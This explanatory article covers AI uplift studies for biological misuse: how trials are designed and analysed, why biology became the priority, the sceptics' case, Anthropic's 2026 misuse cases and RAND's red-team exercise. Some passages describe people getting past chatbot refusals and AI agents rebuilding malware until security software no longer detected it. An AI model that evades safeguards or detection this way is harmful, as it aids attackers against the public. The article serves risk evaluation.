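# Measuring how much AI helps with biological misuse

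## What uplift means and how a trial measures it

An uplift assessment measures how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with an AI system than with only their existing resources, usually a computer and an internet connection. The AI systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies use these assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. Several have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say they will add protections. They often define these thresholds by how much a model would help someone who lacks training.

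Uplift is the increase in a non-specialist's ability to plan or carry out misuse that comes from a model rather than from public tools, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts only what a model adds to documents, search engines and software that anyone can already get. Policy writers call this addition the marginal risk.

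A model's answer to a dangerous question doesn't show how much the model helped, because that also depends on what the user could have done without it. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct and alarming paragraph about microbiology. If the user could have found the same paragraph in a textbook with a two-minute search, the chatbot saved them two minutes. If they would otherwise have read for a month, misunderstood half of it and given up, the chatbot helped a great deal. A model could also help a good deal without ever printing anything a reviewer would flag, by explaining ordinary techniques and correcting mistakes.

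Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. They call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Statisticians prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative.

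### Four kinds of evidence

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts biological tests of AI into question benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. Controlled studies take place either on a computer or in a wet lab, where people handle cells, liquids and biological materials.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker by questioning the model, pressing it when it refuses, and judging its answers. One harmful transcript proves that the model can produce such material, and there is probably no substitute for red-teaming in finding unexpected failures. But experts know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, while beginners may not. Vaccaro and colleagues add that these exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone asks whether a user could act on it, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what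 a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to the model alone. It is easy to repeat, so testers can compare models within the few days a company may have before a launch. Because no user takes part, a score measures the model's knowledge and not how much the model improves a person's performance. For some years this limitation hardly mattered, because a model that scored well below experts gave some reassurance. In an essay from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, one of the researchers behind a large wet-lab trial points out that benchmarks no longer give this reassurance, since models now beat experts on most of the biology ones. A high score cannot rule out danger, but it also does not establish that a beginner could use what the model knows. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM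 (ChemBio)* that readers of a company's report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's best performance.

In computer-based controlled trials, some participants work with the model and others without it, on text, sequences or data. Gupta and colleagues had people without specialist training write attack plans, which experts then graded without knowing who had used the model. Their design measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with revising an existing one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial that used question sets and programming tasks instead. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, while 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Trials like these can show that access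 to a model caused better answers or plans, but not that a plan would work. Nobody will carry out the plans, so a grader's estimate that one has a 30% chance of success remains an untested opinion.

In wet-lab trials, researchers watch people do the physical work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, use the term "real uplift" for what these trials look for, to distinguish it from a gain in knowledge. They argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person. These trials are slow. The one described in the METR essay enrolled 153 beginners for eight weeks, cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. It also tested only beginners, on well-established procedures. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts with something new would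 be harder, because experts are scarce and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research.

### Random assignment and the baseline

A computer assigns the model at random, so aptitude, motivation and prior knowledge differ between the groups only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much chance is likely to matter. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, the AI users might do better because they were more able or more motivated. Researchers should compare the groups as assigned, even if some people in the AI group barely use the model, because dropping those people would bring self-selection back in.

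The control group works without the model being tested and supplies the baseline, so the measured uplift depends heavily on what that group may use. Paskov and colleagues found wide variation: some studies allow only basic internet search, while others give the control group human experts or other software. A weak baseline inflates measured uplift, and an outdated one can too. But if each new model is compared with a control group that already has last year's model, every trial may report a small gain while the total rise since 2022 becomes very large. One of their interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Either choice can be right, depending on whether the trial is meant to measure what the new release adds or how much AI has added altogether.

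Other problems come from the technology. Control participants can cheat, because a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug. The developer can update the model during a trial. Participants always know whether they have the AI, so their confidence and effort may change along with their capability. Researchers can hide group assignments only from the graders. Skill with chatbots also varies, and a beginner who prompts badly today may prompt well in six months. Vaccaro and colleagues want a further condition in which the model attempts the task alone. Without it, a good result may only mean that participants pasted in the model's output.

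### One example, three figures

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, 10 people in the control group and 20 in the AI group finish the task.

The risk difference is 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points, which means that ten more people succeed out of every hundred who try. To estimate how many more capable people a model might create, a government needs this figure and a guess at how many would try.

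The risk ratio is 20% divided by 10%, which is 2. It answers the question of how many times likelier success becomes. ("Risk" is a habit from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.)

The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The AI group's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the control group's are 10 to 90, or about 0.11, so the ratio is 2.25. Few people want this number for its own sake. It appears in papers because logistic regression, the standard method for adjusting a yes-or-no result for differences such as prior education, produces it. When success is rare it almost equals the risk ratio. When success is common it runs well above it, and a reader who takes it for "times likelier" will exaggerate the effect. These three invented trials all have a risk ratio of 2:

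| Control group | AI group | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 2.25 |
| 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2 | 6 |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure of uplift, dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They favor it because it has no units, which allows comparison across tasks. This is reasonable for success rates but less reliable for graded scores, because the ratio depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 10 marks to 20 gives a ratio of 2, but if the rubric had given everyone an extra 20 marks for trivial steps, the same improvement would run from 30 to 40 and the ratio would fall to 1.33.

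The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds, because it divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial the control group might just have been unlucky. If none of ten people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% by the usual 95% standard.

### How sure the figures are

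The invented trial's difference of 10 points is an estimate, and a different group of 200 people would have produced a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For this trial, it runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 points. With 20 people per group and the same percentages, it would run from about −12 to 32 points, which is compatible with either worse performance or a very large gain.

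A credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior, a stated view of what was plausible beforehand. Most readers want a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, and a 95% credible interval is such a range, given the prior and the data. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the invented trial gives a probability of roughly 97% that the AI group's true rate is higher. A sceptical prior would lower that probability, so the analyst has to report which prior was used.

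Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If 10% of people would succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial with 100 people per group has only about 50% power, so it would miss the doubling about half the time. It takes about 200 people per group to reach 80% power and about 330 to reach 95%.

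The power a trial needs depends on which mistake is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They would size the trial to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold gain. From a 10% baseline, that takes only a little over 30 people per group, but a trial of that size would miss a doubling about four times in five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more concerned with false positives. It sets the significance threshold for new claims at 0.5% instead of 5%, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Detecting the doubling in the invented case with 95% power at that threshold would take about 500 people per group. Both papers also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which let readers apply either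 standard.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten participants and would replace formal testing with a detailed record of where beginners go wrong. That is sensible with so few people, and the record may explain how AI help works, which a success rate cannot. But it does not measure the size of the effect, which is needed to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

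A trial may find no significant difference only because it was small, so that result alone does not show that uplift is negligible. To show that, researchers must say in advance what counts as negligible, perhaps less than 5 points, and then show that the plausible range for uplift falls inside that limit. Statisticians call this equivalence testing.

### Stages, tacit knowledge and proxy tasks

Studies of biological misuse usually divide the path to an attack into broad stages: planning, acquiring materials, production, preparation for use, and release. The divisions vary, so two papers may use the same stage name for slightly different work. The Frontier Model Forum, for instance, has separate headings for design and for amplifying an attack's effects. Most trials cover one stage or a few, and it is hard to work out how gains at separate stages combine. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues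 interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

The stages also differ in how much tacit knowledge they need. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells look unhealthy. A written answer may convey little of it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of the 153-person trial, suggests that demonstration may convey it better than text. This is one reason a model's exam results might overstate how much it helps with lab work.

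Ethics and law rule out testing people on actual biological misuse, so trials use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a proxy to be safe first, and then hard enough that few or none of the control group can finish it. If 90% of the control group succeed, even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points, and the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.11. A task that nobody can finish is just as uninformative, so they suggest splitting the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. They also suggest making an easy task harder with tight time limits or mislabelled samples, though each artificial obstacle makes the task less like the work it stands for.

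Nobody has yet shown how well success on a proxy predicts success on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues outline a method that rates tasks on 18 features, such as complexity and the expertise required, and checks whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. A full check would also require measuring uplift on the dangerous task itself, which proxies are meant to avoid, so in practice researchers can test the method only on harmless tasks and must extrapolate. Trials also use students, professionals and laboratory employees as stand-ins for attackers, though their motives and persistence may be nothing like an attacker's.

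## Why biology became the standard test of AI misuse

AI companies have given biology special attention, although a controlled trial could also measure how much AI helps with fraud, hacking or most other kinds of misuse. By September 2025, every safety framework from a leading AI lab mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

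Supporters of using biology as the standard test give five main reasons. An outbreak could spread far beyond the place of release. Lack of expertise seemed to be what stopped willing attackers. The same research serves medicine and weapons. Language models learn well from scientific text. And biosecurity, the work of preventing the misuse of dangerous biological agents, already had experts, funders and rules.

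### Severity, dual use and a ready-made field

Most weapons harm only people nearby, whereas a contagious virus could spread around the world. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, put deaths from Covid-19 at 20 million or more, which they think exceeds the toll of a large nuclear explosion in a major city. This is probably the strongest of the five reasons, but it applies only to contagious agents. Neither anthrax nor toxins normally pass from person to person, and the best-known modern attackers used or tried to use one or the other. The fear of a deliberate pandemic is therefore based on natural pandemics rather than any recent attack.

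Biology is also dual use, meaning that the same work can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Research on how a bird virus adapts to mammals can help scientists spot a coming pandemic, but it could also help someone start one. A company that refuses every question about viruses will fail doctors and vaccine researchers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its model Claude Fable 5, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The harm to legitimate users is a good reason to measure uplift before restricting a model. But chemistry and computer security are dual use as well, so being dual use doesn't explain why biology came first.

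Biology is not the only subject that language models can learn from text. They also learn chemistry this way, and they learn programming particularly well. But much biological knowledge is available in papers, textbooks and online discussions, and Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting. Language models are also only one of the relevant kinds of AI. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates them from biological design tools, which work on data such as protein and DNA sequences. The concern with language models is mainly that they could give more people access to existing capabilities.

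Biological misuse was easier to test because biosecurity was already a field with its own experts, though that has no bearing on how large the risk is. Governments had agreed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and they later added rules for laboratories and dangerous materials, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues recount in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Foundations were also funding research long before chatbots, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supported *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues of a Japanese cult's weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) called it lucky that national-security circles already had people who could help design tests. One consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed.

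### Was expertise the barrier?

Few people want to commit mass murder, and few of those who do are trained biologists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will weaken this safeguard by giving the necessary skills to people who already have the motive. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* presents his argument alongside the reassuring fact that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. This suggests that trained biologists seldom want to attack anyone, but we can infer much less from it about people who want to attack and lack the skills.

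The risk of a biological attack depends partly on how many people are capable of one. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If each had, for illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years on average. If AI raised the number of capable people to 300,000, and the newcomers were equally likely to attempt an attack, there would be one about every three years. Amodei worries that some of the newcomers would be more willing than the existing group. The important unknown is whether AI can enlarge the group like this.

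There is fairly good historical evidence that a lack of expertise stopped past attackers, but it is much less clear that a chatbot could have supplied that expertise.

The main case is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also spent years on biological weapons, and it had money, scientifically trained members and a 200-square-metre laboratory with an electron microscope. Yet *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that it failed in ten attempts to spread anthrax or botulinum toxin. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 118 complaints from residents about the smell in a single day, but the attack caused no known disease.

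Accounts of the failure differ. *Anthrax revisited* attributes it to a weakened strain that vets use as a vaccine, while Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, describe equipment that worked badly or clogged. Both explanations may be right, but they involve some guesswork because police uncovered only a small part of the programme. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, draws the less comfortable lesson that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group that keeps trying has more chances to benefit from better advice.

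The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Investigators concluded that a US bioweapons researcher sent them, using a sample stolen from his own laboratory, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. He already had the training and the material, so a chatbot would have added little. By Bleek's count, Aum and the letters are the only two known efforts of their kind by non-state attackers. An insider with the right training succeeded and a wealthy group without it failed, which fits the expertise argument, but two cases are weak evidence. Less ambitious attacks are also easier. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning and killed none.

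Governments with far greater resources also struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* draws on interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists, and describes bioweapons development as slow, expensive work that rarely produced the expected results. Much of the necessary skill was tacit, so scientists had to learn it from one another. She argues that success therefore depended on how well a programme organised its people, and that secrecy hindered programmes by limiting how knowledge spread within them.

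This scholarship supports the claim that expertise is a barrier, but it also casts doubt on whether AI can remove it. According to a podcast summary from George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she believes that new tools, including AI, demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, she adds that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. A chatbot might have warned Aum that its strain was harmless. It would have helped less with faulty equipment or hands-on skills, and it could not have fixed bad management. But it might reduce the isolation that secrecy imposes, because a secret group could ask it questions without bringing in an outsider.

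A 2024 Anthropic pilot offers slight evidence that tacit knowledge matters less than this scholarship implies. Eight people tried basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, and Claude made no visible difference. Because the group was so small and the tasks were so simple, the result mainly justified a larger trial.

### How the concern entered AI policy in 2023

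*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the question of whether chatbots provide biological uplift back to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Soice and colleagues published in June 2023. Three groups of three or four non-scientist students and instructors had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group used one computer to query GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models.

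By the end of the hour, the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, described how laboratories produce them, and suggested where someone might get materials or hire skilled help. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them, while the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a virus as a pandemic threat, language models would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

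The exercise could not support such a strong claim. No group worked without chatbots, so nobody knows how much the students would have found with a search engine in the same hour. The students could also search the web on their own devices, which makes it hard to tell what came from the chatbots. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they were not typical beginners. Nobody tested whether they could have acted on the answers.

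Soice and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" and accepted that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through causing a pandemic. They did provide good evidence that chatbot safeguards were weak in early 2023, a finding that did not require a control group.

A month later, Anthropic described six months of expert red-teaming in biology, which it treated as a test project for work on other national-security threats. Biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours with a model, using an interface without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic judged that models could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought serious risks could arise within two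 to three years.

Anthropic had not yet made that comparison with the internet, and listed a test against a search engine among its future experiments. It kept the detailed findings private because they were sensitive, so outsiders could not check its judgement. Early in 2026, near the end of the two-to-three-year window, Transformer reported that no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened. Such warnings are hard to test, because the absence of an attack does not refute a warning about risk.

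The US government seems to have made biological misuse of AI a priority before anyone had published a controlled measurement of uplift. Amodei raised the subject in testimony to the US Senate, and on 21 July 2023 Anthropic and other companies made commitments at the White House that included testing for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. President Biden's executive order later that year called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological and other weapons. It also set a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The international AI summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and the European Union's AI Act also addressed the subject. In the review by Peppin and colleagues, the earliest studies to compare chatbots with the internet date from 2024. Making policy before such measurements exist can be reasonable when the possible harm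 is very large, but it means that the early policy is not itself evidence of the risk.

### Chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse

Aum killed people with a chemical weapon after failing with biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study of the cult, attributed the difference to skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explained that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while someone with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. If AI mainly supplies written instructions, it might help more with chemistry than with biology. Chan and colleagues also describe how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model toward toxicity, and it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Turning such a list into a weapon would still take much more work. Chemicals do not reproduce, so the harm stays closer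 to the place of release.

A nuclear weapon could kill far more people than most chemical attacks, but it requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot cannot supply. For biological weapons, according to Ouagrham-Gormley, knowledge is a greater obstacle than materials. Anthropic says the material barriers in biology have also been falling, as synthetic DNA, laboratory kits and standard equipment have become cheaper or easier to get. Biology is therefore a more natural choice than nuclear weapons for testing what an AI adviser could change.

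Cyber misuse is much easier to study than biological misuse. Testers can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it from beginning to end without hurting anyone. They can't rehearse a biological attack this way, so they have to rely on proxy tasks.

Researchers can also study real cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, with at least one Russian-speaking operator, that targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage. When security software detected the operation's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. In a separate criminal case, attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. These cases show that people do serious harm with AI's help, but they are weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because there is no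 control group to show how long the same attackers would have needed without it.

The case for putting biology ahead of these other fields is both that the harm could spread and that lack of knowledge is a large part of what prevents it. Evidence of actual misuse is stronger for cyber. The priorities in a policy framework from Anthropic are biology, cyber, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. Chemical and nuclear weapons are not among them.

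### The sceptics' case

Peppin and colleagues, who included researchers at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, published a sceptical review in December 2024. They found four early studies of chatbots. The study by Soice and colleagues did not compare using a chatbot with using the internet alone, and studies by RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not give full statistics.

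Peppin and colleagues' other main objection is that getting information is only an early step towards an attack. Attackers still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and they knew of no study that connected better information with success at those later stages. Peppin and colleagues recommend analysing every stage and paying more attention to AI built specifically for biology. They are sceptical about those tools too, because using them well takes expertise and training data are scarce. They conclude that biological harm from AI is "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", though they consider it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility.

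The sceptics' objection about later stages is sound, and the laboratory trial with 153 beginners was partly a response to it. They also infer from the early results that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk, but the RAND and OpenAI studies, with 45 and 100 participants, were probably too small to show that. More recent evidence partly supports the sceptics. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues concluded that AI does provide uplift, but mainly on digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek news site Enikos.

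Early sceptics also argued that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine could find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on biology, answers in *Transformer* that receiving a synthesised answer is very different in practice from "trying and probably failing" to collect the pieces. Anthropic similarly argues that a website can't respond to troubleshooting questions when a procedure goes wrong. This disagreement is about the size of uplift, so trials can settle at least part of it.

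Records of past attacks can't show how many attackers there are. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* gives an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. But Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities stopped, or how many people gave up because the work was too hard, Enikos reports. If many gave up for that reason, the low count is a poor guide to what would happen once the work became easier.

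Biological risk also competes with more common harms for attention, and Peppin and colleagues ask whether the evidence justifies the resources it receives. In two weeks of April 2026, according to Anthropic, one network of deceptive dating apps used Claude-powered personas in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The company responds to the objection about priorities by saying that it also works on fraud, malware and influence operations, and that biology is a low-probability, high-impact risk. Waiting for many cases would make no sense for such a risk. But this defence relies on a probability that nobody can estimate well, and imagining a large enough harm can justify almost any amount of spending.

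### What Anthropic reported in September 2026

Evidence from actual use was scarce until September 2026, when Anthropic published five biological cases from its own platform. It knew of no other private company that had released such evidence. In the New York Times, Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, wrote that the company had disrupted "several potential plots". Anthropic's own account is more cautious. It describes the users as working scientists and adds: "We do not assert that they intended harm." The word "blocked" also fits only some of what happened:

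| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application for work to enhance a mosquito-borne virus | Safeguards blocked the requests, but Claude later helped to edit related research papers |
| Planning of experiments on bird flu in mammals | Safeguards on stronger models confined the researcher to weaker ones, which helped for weeks |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
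| A catalogue of venom components and a system for redesigning them | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Computer-based redesign of toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

Anthropic says it designed its filters mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The poxvirus application was about weakening a virus, and the venom and toxin projects had largely therapeutic aims, so the filters didn't block them. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help in the bird flu case. It banned the accounts it found, but the operator of the platform behind the first case was back within days.

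Anthropic became suspicious partly because the users were reaching Claude from regions where it does not offer service, and some had links to military or state research. This is weak evidence of intent, since a scientist in such a region may disguise an account just to use a tool that colleagues elsewhere have. Researchers may also not know the purpose of their own project. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive. A 30-day search of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents its cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of state-linked dual-use research that uses its models despite its restrictions.

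The cases mainly support the argument from dual use, because even with detailed records Anthropic often couldn't tell medical research from weapons research. They add little to the argument about unskilled attackers, since these users were already scientists and some had access to specialist laboratories. Outsiders cannot check the account, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The report also has no baseline for measuring how much Claude helped. Claude drafted a grant application in an hour, but the report does not estimate how long the scientist would have taken alone, or whether the research would have gone ahead anyway.

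## RAND's red-team exercise on attack planning, 2023–2024

Unlike the MIT classroom exercise, RAND's had a control group, and it gave participants weeks instead of an hour. RAND's preliminary report, *A Red-Team Approach* (October 2023), found that language models could produce worrying text about biological attacks but left open whether this would help anyone in practice. The results, published in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), showed no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone.

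### The teams and their task

Forty-five researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, played attackers in teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of the 15 teams. RAND wrote four scenarios, about a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario specified the attackers' aims, the location, the target population and the available resources.

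Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two chatbots, Model A or Model B. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the models, because it didn't want readers to draw conclusions about particular products from individual examples.

Each team of three had seven weeks to produce a written plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours, for a maximum of 240 hours per team. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The teams could use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web or printed material. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the exercise tested only planning.

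### How the judges scored the plans

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The biology experts rated biological feasibility and the security experts rated operational feasibility, both given the resources in the scenario. Scores of 1 to 3 meant that a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory.

The judges first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained their score first, then the judge who had given the highest, then the others. After the discussion, they submitted final scores.

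Mouton and colleagues combined the scores for biological and operational feasibility into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a viability score of 3. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other gets only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. This method is sensible because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

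The scale's wording is inconsistent. A plan scored 6 needs "minimal adjustment", but a plan scored 7, which should be better, needs "moderate adaptation". This probably made little difference, because no plan averaged more than 5.75 for either kind of feasibility.

### What the scores showed

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 on viability, and the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The table shows how many points higher or lower the chatbot teams scored than the internet-only teams. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the chatbots had no effect.

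| | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | +0.88 (p = 0.14) |
| Model B | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) |
| Both models | −0.22 (p = 0.64) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |

None of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest p-value is 0.14, for Model A's advantage in operational feasibility, and one value that low is unsurprising among nine comparisons.

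The plans were also poor in absolute terms. The best in the main comparison scored 5.11, and none was detailed and accurate enough to support an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lack of a difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the exercise may have kept them from producing a workable plan, or biological attacks may be very hard to plan. Either of the first two could have hidden a benefit from the chatbots. They support the third by citing the rarity of biological attacks in terrorism records.

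The chatbots produced some alarming text, including discussion of how to obtain and use dangerous agents. Mouton and colleagues reviewed all the chat logs and judged that this material generally matched what was already public. The scores are better evidence of this than the logs, because the internet-only teams had to find and assemble the public information themselves, and their plans were about as good as those of the teams with chatbots.

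### How large a benefit the exercise could have missed

The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points for the effect of having a chatbot. This is fairly good evidence that the two models together did not improve plans by much more than a point under these conditions, but a gain of half a point would also fit the data. For Model A alone, with only four teams, the interval is about −1.8 to 2.0 points.

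According to Mouton and colleagues, their sample was large enough to detect a change of about one point. The measured difference had to be roughly that large to count as significant. But if the true effect had been exactly one point, the measured difference would have fallen short of that about half the time. The true benefit would have had to be about 1.4 points for the exercise to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

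### Teams with unusual skills

RAND gave one of the scenarios to three more teams, all of which had a chatbot. Two of them, which RAND called crimson cells, had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25 for viability, while the internet-only team on the same scenario scored 3.57. (The weaker team's separate scores for biology and operations imply 1.94 instead of 1.25, but it comes last either way.)

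RAND added the third team, the black cell, after seeing other teams struggle to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at getting past chatbots' refusals but had no biological or operational experience. They scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

The exercise doesn't show that chatbots help people who know how to use them but do little for everyone else. No inexperienced team worked without a chatbot, so the crimson cells might have done even worse without one. The black cell's chat logs and interviews suggest that its success had little to do with the model. Its members did well on biology mainly because they read the academic literature carefully, and they didn't rely on the model for the central tactics of their plan.

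The black cell's score was probably also too high. Only four judges rated its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put the black cell at about 4.7, still the second-highest score.

The extra teams are more informative about differences between people. On this scenario, the scores of the three teams with Model B ranged from 1.25 to 5.24. The average scores of teams with and without a chatbot differed by 0.22 points. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to a model. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the exercise for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered this a valuable insight. The large differences between teams are also the exercise's main statistical problem, because they make a small effect of the chatbot very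 hard to detect.

### Weaknesses of the design

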